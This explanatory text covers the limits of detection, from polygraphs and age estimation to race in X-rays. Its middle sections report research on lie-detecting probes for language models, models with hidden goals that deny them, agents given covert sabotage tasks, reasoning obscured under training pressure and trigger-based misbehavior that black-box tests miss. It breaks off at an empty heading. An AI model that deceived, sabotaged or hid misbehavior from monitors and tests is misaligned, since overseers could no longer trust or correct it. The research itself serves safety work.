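A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signals while an examiner asks questions. In the common *comparison question* format, the examiner asks some questions about the incident under investigation and others about misdeeds in general. In theory, innocent people react more strongly to the general questions.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why the physiological signals a polygraph records are ambiguous. Fear of being judged deceptive affects these signals, but honest people can feel that fear too, and anxiety about the test has similar effects. The council concluded that this ambiguity is inherent in the measurements and that better technique would bring only modest gains. It based this conclusion about the information in the input on physiology rather than on a calculated limit.

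The council's estimate of accuracy came from 57 studies. The laboratory studies, many of which used a mock crime, covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median AUROC in these studies was 0.86. The seven field studies covered 582 real examinations and had a median of 0.89. Bodily signals thus contained much more information about lying than strangers' faces did. But at a false positive rate of about 10%, the share of deceptive people detected ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

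The National Research Council believed that even these medians overstated the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary police use. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose, and laboratory examiners follow procedures more carefully than examiners in the field. Researchers in field studies often relied on confessions to establish who had lied. An examination can lead to a confession, so the cases with a known answer may be the ones where the test worked. Examiners who had already seen the evidence may also have interpreted the charts to fit it.

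Another format, the *concealed information test*, checks for a reaction to a detail that only somebody involved would recognize, such as the type of stolen object. Its median AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for comparison questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is designed to detect recognition instead of lying, and bodily signals may reveal recognition more directly. However, an innocent witness could also recognize the detail.

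All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, but the US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen employees for spying. To illustrate the problem, the council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an AUROC of 0.90, which was higher than it thought the research justified.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
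|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The council called this an unacceptable choice and judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees. It added that screening might still deter people or prompt admissions if they believe the test works.

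Spies may also try to beat the test. People can deliberately alter every signal that a polygraph measures, and some laboratory experiments suggest that this can help a liar pass. A polygraph that is highly accurate on cooperative volunteers may therefore be less accurate on spies.

Polygraph supporters have since claimed accuracies of 90% or more for comparison questions. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the newer research and concluded that the quality of research had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood. The dispute continues, and an analysis of 138 datasets concluded that the technique can be accurate and that laboratory results apply to real cases.

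### Reading a model's activations

Heart rate reflects how a person feels about being questioned. A language model's activations are part of the computation that produces its answer, so they might be more closely tied to what the model treats as true than heart rate is to what a person believes. Researchers train activation probes, the kind of classifier Schwarz used for harmful requests, to detect what the model treats as true.

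Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained several probes to detect deception. They trained one to distinguish statements of scientific fact that followed an instruction to be honest from the same statements following an instruction to be dishonest. They trained another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

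von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these and other probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. Their 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers in total.

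This comparison is confounded because every true answer follows an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), while every false answer follows a character's prompt. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

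A third test checked whether the probes were responding to obedience instead of truth. For example, the model might have to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranked the true answer as more truthful.

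| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
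| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.032 did far worse than guessing, which would score about 0.5. It ranked nearly every obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one, so it had picked up a strong signal for something other than truth. In most of the training data, honest answers were also obedient, so the probes could fit that data without separating the two.

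von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. Their probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed its training for that purpose, but it also did best on the characters. Across all three models its AUROC on the character tests never fell below 0.900. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

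Testing a detector mostly on instructed deception can also overstate its accuracy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from deception that researchers had instructed, but barely recognized deception that arose without an instruction. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test answers from the paper's larger model were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every instructed case and no spontaneous ones would still catch 96% of the total.

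### Identical denials from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that activations can provide information that the text doesn't. It used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models deny having a particular goal. The denial is a lie from the model that has the goal and honest from the other.

When the models' written reasoning is removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which denials are lies. A probe on the models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, which implies that the total variation distance between the two sets of activations is at least about 0.91.

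This does not conflict with the data processing inequality. A model computes its activations from the text and its *weights*, the numbers set in training. Anyone with both could compute the activations too. But when two models can produce the same text, the activations depend on which model is running and what it learned in training, even though the text is the same.

Two models can differ in many ways, so a probe might separate them without detecting any lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues made this less likely by training the probe on a separate collection of 163,016 transcripts called FIBS. In most of these, a model gives a true or false answer, is asked something like "Did you answer accurately?", and replies truthfully or falsely. The probe then had to generalize to denials of a hidden goal. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting, but that was because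 of the probes they used, not because the activations lacked the information.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their ordinary work. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On 14 scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text-based monitor that saw only the agent's actions. Sabotage usually leaves evidence in the actions, so reading activations added less here than for the identical denials.

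A high AUROC can again accompany weak performance at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents under pressure. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the runs with false statements at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. These false positive rates are per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

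The *AgentDecept* agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal states, so it must have used evidence in the transcripts. Its success therefore doesn't show whether Gemini's activations reveal a lie that the text conceals.

### The difficulty of labeling deception

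All these error rates depend on correctly labeled test cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Without them, nobody can measure how well a detector recognizes strategic deception.

Behavior can mislead without any intention to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behavior when the owner is plainly skeptical. Similar doubts apply to a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. They rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It might be hiding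 its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing that way.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a false statement is deceptive. An actor who says false lines on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, and the same may be true of a model that recognizes a fictional scene. In one test, the system prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts of this kind, it often named an AI safety researcher.

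A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be mislabeling an honest mistake. By contrast, models playing characters in the secret service test and similar tests almost always returned to their real identity when told to stop role-playing.

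An observer can often infer what people and animals believe from their actions, because their goals are fairly clear. A hungry person who walks past a cupboard probably doesn't know there is food in it. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and its only actions in a conversation are more words. If it contradicts itself, there may be no other evidence about which statement it believes.

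One reply is to stop trying to label intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief:

- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact consistently once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it.
- The model performed well in training that required it to learn the fact.

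Smith and colleagues had thought this approach promising, because lies are easier to produce than strategic deception and because a detector could be combined with follow-up questions. However, they warned that role-play and changed beliefs make falsehoods hard to label too, and noted that training sometimes fails to give a model the intended belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues grant that their definition avoids many of the problems but not all. It also leaves out true but misleading statements.

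The result for the identical denials partly answers the doubts about the labels. If the training had often failed to give the models their intended goals, many labels would be wrong, and a probe trained on other material would be unlikely to reach an AUROC of 0.995. The labels must therefore correspond to some consistent difference in the activations, though, as the obedience test showed, that difference may not be belief.

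von Klinski and colleagues chose another definition. For them, a model lies whenever it contradicts what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if it is playing a flat-earther. They defend this on grounds of safety, since users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. The definition gives clear labels, but it makes the actor on stage a liar. A company that wants to catch false answers might accept that, whereas one that wants to catch a model plotting against it would need a different label.

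Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. They also point out that a detector can work only if lies have something in common inside the model. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might deceive people, but the table would store them in the same way as the rest. Real models work differently, and the probe results suggest that at least some kinds of lie share a pattern.

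### Written reasoning as evidence

Researchers can also use a model's chain-of-thought, its written reasoning, to label deception. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about its aim. Smith and colleagues consider such statements sound evidence for current models, but warn that they leave out any deception the model doesn't write down. A detector tested only on these labels might recognize only written admissions.

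Training can weaken this evidence. Smith and colleagues warn that a model may learn to obscure its reasoning if its rewards depend on what it writes there, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning of leading models. In an invented example, a model takes 1,000 shortcuts in its tasks and mentions 900 of them. After training that penalizes any mention of a shortcut, it takes 600 and mentions 360. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 60% improvement, even though the unmentioned ones rose from 100 to 240.

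In this example, a monitor that looked for admissions in the reasoning could catch at most 90% of the shortcuts before the penalty and at most 60% afterwards. A better monitor could not find the missing admissions in the same text, but one that also examined the model's actions might find other traces of the shortcuts. An error rate measured before a round of training may therefore be wrong afterwards.

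### Misbehavior that tests never trigger

Developers can also test whether a model is safe without reading its activations or reasoning. In *black-box* evaluation, a tester sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava studies a model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs and otherwise gives the same outputs as a safe model.

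If each test has a probability ε of containing a trigger, then the probability that at least one of m tests does so is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

**P(at least one trigger in m tests) ≤ mε.**

If one test input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have at most a 1% chance of including it. At least 99% of the time, then, the safe and unsafe models produce identical test records. A classifier that sees only the record therefore receives the same input for both (a collision). A tester who initially thought the two models equally likely would still give the unsafe one a probability of 49.75% after 10,000 clean, independent tests. The tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger.

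Srivastava turns this into a limit on how well a tester can estimate the risk in actual use. Let δ be the share of inputs in use that contain a trigger, and L the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models that differ only on triggers produce the same record of m independent tests with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. By the earlier formula for the lowest average error, the tester picks the wrong model at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ of the time. Each wrong choice puts the risk estimate off by at least half of δL, the difference in risk between the two models. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore

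expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If triggers occur in one in a million tests but one in ten real inputs, and L is 1, the true risk is either zero or 10%. After 10,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 2.5 percentage points.

Srivastava shows that choosing each test in light of the earlier answers need not help the tester. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs by a mathematical function that the tester doesn't know. Until the tester tries a trigger, the model answers as a safe model would, which gives no clue about where the triggers are, so the mε limit still holds. In this construction, however, triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing, and the guaranteed error in the risk estimate is correspondingly tiny. For triggers that are common in use but out of reach of a tester who can choose any input, Srivastava needs a further assumption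 from cryptography. Somebody where the model is used must hold a secret that makes triggers easy to produce, and the tester must be unable to compute them without it.

The theorems describe the worst possible models, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The theorems also require the unsafe model to match the safe one perfectly on every other input, and a model that gave even slight hints elsewhere might be easier to catch. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow. A tester who suspects that snow is the problem can run more tests in snow, which raises ε. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is harder to deal with, because the tester has to make the test look like real use.

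Reading the model's internals can avoid the limit. Srivastava considers a probe that detects whether the model is in its unsafe state. The probe's quality, γ, is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If γ is above zero, an evaluator with samples from actual use can correct for the probe's errors and estimate the risk. The number of samples needed grows with 1/γ², so a probe with a γ of 0.3 needs nine times as many as one with a γ of 0.9. But the evaluator must know the probe's two error rates to make the correction, and measuring them requires correctly labeled examples of the hidden state. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception.

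## Minors and adults, judged from faces or chat behaviour

Researchers who study deception struggle to label their test cases, but a birth certificate shows whether someone is 17 or 18. Age is therefore a case where the label is clear but the signal is weak. A person legally becomes an adult on one birthday, but faces and habits change gradually over years, so a photograph taken on someone's 18th birthday looks much like one taken the day before.

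### Telling 17 from 18

Suppose that people's apparent age equals their true age plus random noise, and that the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two thirds of people then look within three years of their real age. A classifier that receives only apparent age has to separate two bell curves centered on 17 and 18. The best rule is to call everyone who looks older than 17½ an adult, and its error rate on both groups is

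Φ(−1/(2 × 3)) ≈ 43%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is about 0.13, so ½(1 − TV) gives the same 43%.

The error falls slowly as the noise is reduced. For people whose ages differ by exactly a year, the lowest possible error is 40% when the noise has a standard deviation of 2 years and 31% when it is 1 year. Getting the error down to 5% would require a standard deviation of about 0.3 years. For people on their 18th birthday and people one day before it, the lowest possible error is 49.98% with a standard deviation of 3 years.

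Operators who must check ages usually avoid this comparison by setting a *challenge age* well above the legal one. With a legal limit of 18, they might accept anyone who looks 25 or older and ask everyone else for further proof. The table shows what share of people would pass under each rule if the noise were 3 years.

| True age | Looks 18 or older | Looks 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 0.01% |
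| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 1% |
| 21 | 84% | 9% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A cut-off of 25 stops nearly all 17-year-olds, but it also sends 99% of 18-year-olds to a second check, so young adults bear most of the inconvenience. With this cut-off, the classifier only has to separate people who are clearly over 18 from people who might not be, and a noisy signal is good enough for that. The operator relies on the second check to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, and that check can use an identity document with a date of birth.

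### NIST's tests of age estimation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results in a decade, for six commercial algorithms. NIST tested them on about 11.5 million photographs from four government collections: 6.2 million visa photographs taken in Mexico, 2.7 million webcam pictures from border crossings, 1.5 million police mugshots and 1.1 million portraits from immigration offices. Records accompanying the photographs gave each person's age.

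NIST's primary accuracy measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of years by which an estimate misses in either direction. On the visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. On the immigration portraits of people aged 18 to 24, the six algorithms had mean absolute errors of 3.0 to 4.1 years. NIST has kept the test open, and by August 2025 Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms, the best of which had an error of 2.2 years on the same portraits. The bell-curve noise in the example above, with a standard deviation of 3 years, has a mean absolute error of 2.4 years, which is realistic for good software and good photographs.

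A minor passes a cut-off of 25 only when the software overestimates their age by many years, and an average error in years doesn't show how often that happens. NIST therefore also measures the share of minors who pass and the share of adults who fail. The next table gives these rates for the immigration portraits at this cut-off. The rates for single ages are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. The last column covers adults aged 18 to 71, with each age counted equally.

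| Algorithm and submission date | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 18-year-olds who pass | Adults sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology, October 2023 | 20.0% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Yoti, September 2023 | 1.8% | 11.0% | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| Incode, September 2023 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| Regula, July 2025 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Idemia, June 2025 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
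| Calculated for noise of 3 years | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 14% |

Idemia's algorithm inconvenienced about as many adults as the calculation predicts but let through almost five times as many 17-year-olds as predicted. The 17-year-olds in NIST's data are about 17½ on average, which explains only a little of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that large overestimates of age are more common than a single bell curve would predict.

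Error rates in age checks based on faces differ between groups. A June 2025 algorithm from Innovatrics passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, but it passed 17% of the young women born in East Africa and none of the young men born in Eastern Europe. Error rates are almost always higher for female faces, and NIST doesn't know why.

Faces also carry less information about exact age in adults than in babies, because a baby's face changes more in a few months than an adult's does in a year. On the visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm in 2024 had a mean absolute error of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

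The rates for 17- and 18-year-olds also put a lower limit on how much the portraits reveal. An algorithm from Viante.AI had the widest gap, passing 37.3% of 17-year-olds and 45.2% of 18-year-olds. TV for these portraits is therefore at least about 0.08, apart from sampling error, so the lowest possible error is at most 46%. This is consistent with the calculated 43%, but it doesn't rule out a much better algorithm. Viante's software is a poor age check in practice because it overestimates most young people's ages by several years. The same flaw makes its rate of sending adults to a second check look excellent, at only 3.6%.

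Developers could also submit a separate program that only checks whether someone is over a given age. None of these programs did better than comparing an age estimate with the cut-off, so turning the estimate into a yes or no doesn't seem to be what reduces accuracy.

Photo quality matters more. Incode's 2023 algorithm had a mean absolute error of 3.0 years on immigration portraits of 18- to 24-year-olds and 4.5 years on border webcam pictures, which are less sharp and often show the head at an angle. In January 2026, NIST's results page began to highlight errors by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

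An algorithm from ROC estimated the ages of women born in South Asia with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years in February 2026, the lowest yet for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By May 15, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, which NIST uses to mean the share of minors who pass, at a cut-off of 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that rate as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

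If that rate is for 17-year-olds, Dermalog has improved greatly on its January 2025 algorithm, which passed 15.2% of them, but the best result in the field has hardly changed from Idemia's 1.9%. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reported in September that no algorithm is best at everything, because the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the population, the image resolution and the cut-off.

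### One face, many estimates

When software estimates that a 17-year-old is 25, the software may be at fault, or the teenager may look 25. Repeated pictures of the same person help distinguish between these explanations.

The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera in the same way. NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures, which show him at ages between 20 and 43. He aged by 1/365 of a year each day, but for the 33 age-estimation algorithms tested by August 2025, the average change in his estimated age between successive pictures ranged from 0.95 to 3.1 years, with a median of 1.6. The pictures differed in clothing, hair, lighting and camera noise, none of which should affect an estimate of age.

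Hanaoka and colleagues found the same thing over a much shorter time. They ran the algorithms on 1,688 frames from a 60-second phone video of Patrick Grother, a 58-year-old member of the team. The estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame, even while he sat almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore his glasses. His age was effectively constant during the video, so these changes are software errors that a better algorithm could remove.

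NIST later extended the test to 482 people, each filmed for 30 seconds while nearly motionless. For each video, it measures how far the single-frame estimates lie from their average. This measures steadiness but not accuracy, since an algorithm that returned "30" for every face would get a perfect score. On Kalina's pictures, the algorithm with the smallest change between pictures, 0.95 years, also had the largest average error, 10.8 years.

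It helps to split each estimate into three parts:

estimate = true age + personal offset + fluctuation.

The offset is the software's consistent error for a given person, and the fluctuation is the error that changes from picture to picture. Averaging the estimates from many pictures of that person reduces the fluctuation but not the offset.

A rough calculation suggests that the offset matters far more than the fluctuation between pictures. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, an average change of 1.6 years between pictures corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. If the total noise is 3 years, the offset must have a standard deviation of about 2.65 years. Unlimited pictures of each person would then reduce the lowest possible error between 17- and 18-year-olds only from 43.4% to 42.5%. The 1.6-year figure comes from one man's pictures, which can't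 represent everyone's, but even a fluctuation of 2 years would lower the error only to 41%.

It is much harder to tell whether the offset comes from the face or the software. The first six algorithms almost never underestimated Kalina's age, and he may look older than he is. But the average error on the same pictures ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years across the 33 algorithms, so most of the offset in the worst ones must come from the software. The 3-year error that remains even in the best algorithm could come from his face, or from a mistake that all the algorithms share, for example because their developers trained them on similar pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that the algorithms might be reacting to something outside the face.

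They add that it "is not clear" whether neural networks can get information from photographs that people cannot, or at least do not. The 43% limit applies to a classifier that receives only apparent age, and a photograph contains far more information than that. Software that found signs of age which people overlook could therefore do better than 43% without contradicting the calculation. The tests of steadiness can't settle the question, because they show that current software wastes some of the information in a picture but not how much uncertainty would remain if it used all of it.

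Another NIST test also gave the software an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age at that time. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports that this lowered the mean absolute error of all five algorithms tested, for example from 3.0 to 2.0 years for Idemia and from 3.0 to 2.6 years for Yoti. An earlier photograph with a known age can show that someone looks old for their age, which a single photograph cannot. Some of the gain may come from the known age itself, if the two photographs were only a few years apart. A website that also knew the date of the earlier photograph could calculate the person's present age and would need the face only to confirm that this was the same person.

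### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, without using photographs. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the account's age, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. A prediction can change as the account's history grows, and it can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

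If the system is unsure or lacks information, it applies the teen protections, which limit content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. An adult wrongly given these protections can prove their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Like a challenge age, this design follows a cautious first guess with a check that uses better information. OpenAI's identity checks for cybersecurity users also supply information that the conversation lacks.

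The second check isn't always decisive, though, because Persona gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction. If the prediction comes from the selfie, it again depends on telling 17 from 18 by face, so an 18-year-old may need a document to get out of teen mode.

Adults soon complained that the system had taken them for teenagers, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their worries about privacy if they had to verify their age. Such complaints show that the error occurs but not how often, because some wrongly flagged adults don't notice the restrictions or don't mind them, and so never complain.

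The only public error rate is for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of them as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder adds that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults. The figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic conversations, which it postponed indefinitely in March.

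OpenAI has since expanded its use of age prediction. On August 18, 2026, it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version is the default for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system predicts to be under 18. Minors whom the system fails to identify get the adult version unless they have given their real age.

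### How much the 12% reveals

A rate of 12% means that the system recognized 88% of minors. How good that is depends on how many adults it wrongly flagged. If it flagged 88% of them too, its flags would not help distinguish minors from adults. With a false positive rate of 5%, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' accounts would be at least 0.83, and with 40% it would be at least 0.48. OpenAI gives no error rates in its announcement or on its help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

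The missing rate also determines who ends up in teen mode. If nine in ten users are adults and the system wrongly flags 5% of them as minors, about a third of the people it puts in teen mode are adults.

OpenAI can lower the 12% rate by flagging more accounts as belonging to minors, but it would then misclassify more adults. The words "at times" suggest that the rate has varied, but it is unclear from the news reports whether the system improved or OpenAI changed the threshold.

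An average miss rate over all minors also hides the higher rate near the legal age limit, where the task is hardest. If the system missed 2% of 13-year-olds, 4% of 14-year-olds, 8% of 15-year-olds, 16% of 16-year-olds and 30% of 17-year-olds, and each age were equally common, the average would be 12%.

Measuring any of these rates requires true ages, which NIST has and OpenAI mostly lacks. If OpenAI tested the system against users' stated ages, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 25 would count as an adult, and correctly classifying that user as a minor would be scored as an error. Users who have verified their age are also a poor sample, because many did so after the system had wrongly flagged them. Neither news report explains how OpenAI established who was a minor.

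Even a complete set of error rates would describe only one system, and a better system might estimate age more accurately from the same accounts. ChatGPT also has no single lowest achievable error, because the input differs from account to account. A new account with three questions about cooking reveals almost nothing about age, but a year of conversations may mention a school year, a driving test or a birthday party, which can reveal age more exactly than any face.

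For other users, a long chat history may not help much. Two classmates, one 17 and the other 18, have the same homework, the same timetable and many of the same interests. More conversations would make it clearer that both are in their last year of school, but not which one is 17.

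## Race, sexual orientation and criminality read from images

In 2022 a large study found that standard image classifiers could tell a patient's race from a medical scan almost without error, though radiologists had widely believed that nobody could. Other researchers have made the opposite mistake, concluding that faces reveal an inner trait such as criminality because their classifiers separated two sets of portraits very well. The two sets also came from different places.

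### Race in medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Most of their data came from three American collections of chest X-rays, which together hold about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. They also used CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The table gives the chest X-ray scores for distinguishing Black patients from Asian and White patients.

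| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray from the collection used in training | 0.98–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan from the collection used in training | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scan from a different collection | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

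Sadasivan and colleagues' bound implies that an AUROC of 0.98 requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.80. The X-rays therefore contained a great deal of information about recorded race, regardless of what radiologists could see in them. An earlier study of 1,296 patients had reached an AUROC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues suspect was due to its training method.

The last three rows of the table test simple explanations for how scans reveal race. For example, heavier patients look different on an X-ray, and heart disease is more common among Black Americans. If the scans reflected race only through age, sex, diagnoses and body build, then by the data processing inequality, no classifier using the scans could beat the ideal classifier using those four facts. Three kinds of model reached at most 0.65 with the facts, compared with more than 0.95 for the images.

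The comparison doesn't rule out disease as an explanation, because a scan can show more than the record does. A diagnosis of heart disease, for example, doesn't include the exact size of the heart. Another result also suggests that disease could be part of the explanation. When the researchers trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUROC was only 0.75. But balancing a collection usually means discarding images, and having fewer images to train on could explain part of the drop.

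Bone density could also have revealed race, because it is higher on average in Black patients and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, the AUROC stayed at 0.94 or above, though some bone may have remained visible.

The researchers then tried to find the signal by damaging the images. Shrinking an X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and the networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. They scored 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also performed well on images that had been filtered to keep only fine texture and that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays.

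### Where the signal might come from

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were using to predict race. It might be some difference in bodies that no one has described, or something about the way hospitals make the images. For example, if a hospital that treats more Black patients also uses a particular machine, a network could predict race by recognizing the machine.

Several results count against that explanation. Networks trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment still recognized race well. Networks trained on one collection also worked on the others, where one radiology department's local habits should not have helped. When the researchers tested a network on re-digitized copies of X-rays, its performance fell but stayed above chance.

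These tests don't rule out every difference in how staff make images. Two patients on the same machine can get different exposure settings or stand in different positions, and hospitals across a country may share the same habits. Gichoya and colleagues write that two of the collections used the same processes for all patients, "presumably independently of race", but they assumed this rather than measuring it. The result for 4-by-4 images leaves the question open, because an image that small contains little more than the pattern of light and dark across the frame, which depends on the exposure and the patient's position as well as the patient's body.

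A hospital might promise that its diagnostic software can't treat patients differently by race because it receives only the X-ray. The study by Gichoya and colleagues refutes that reasoning, whether the signal of race in X-rays comes from the patients or from the machines. It doesn't prove that any particular diagnostic program uses the signal. The researchers measured no new differences in diagnosis, although they cite earlier work in which X-ray software wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones. They also doubt that engineers could remove race from the images, since noise, blurring and cropping all failed to do so.

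### Sex in retinal photographs

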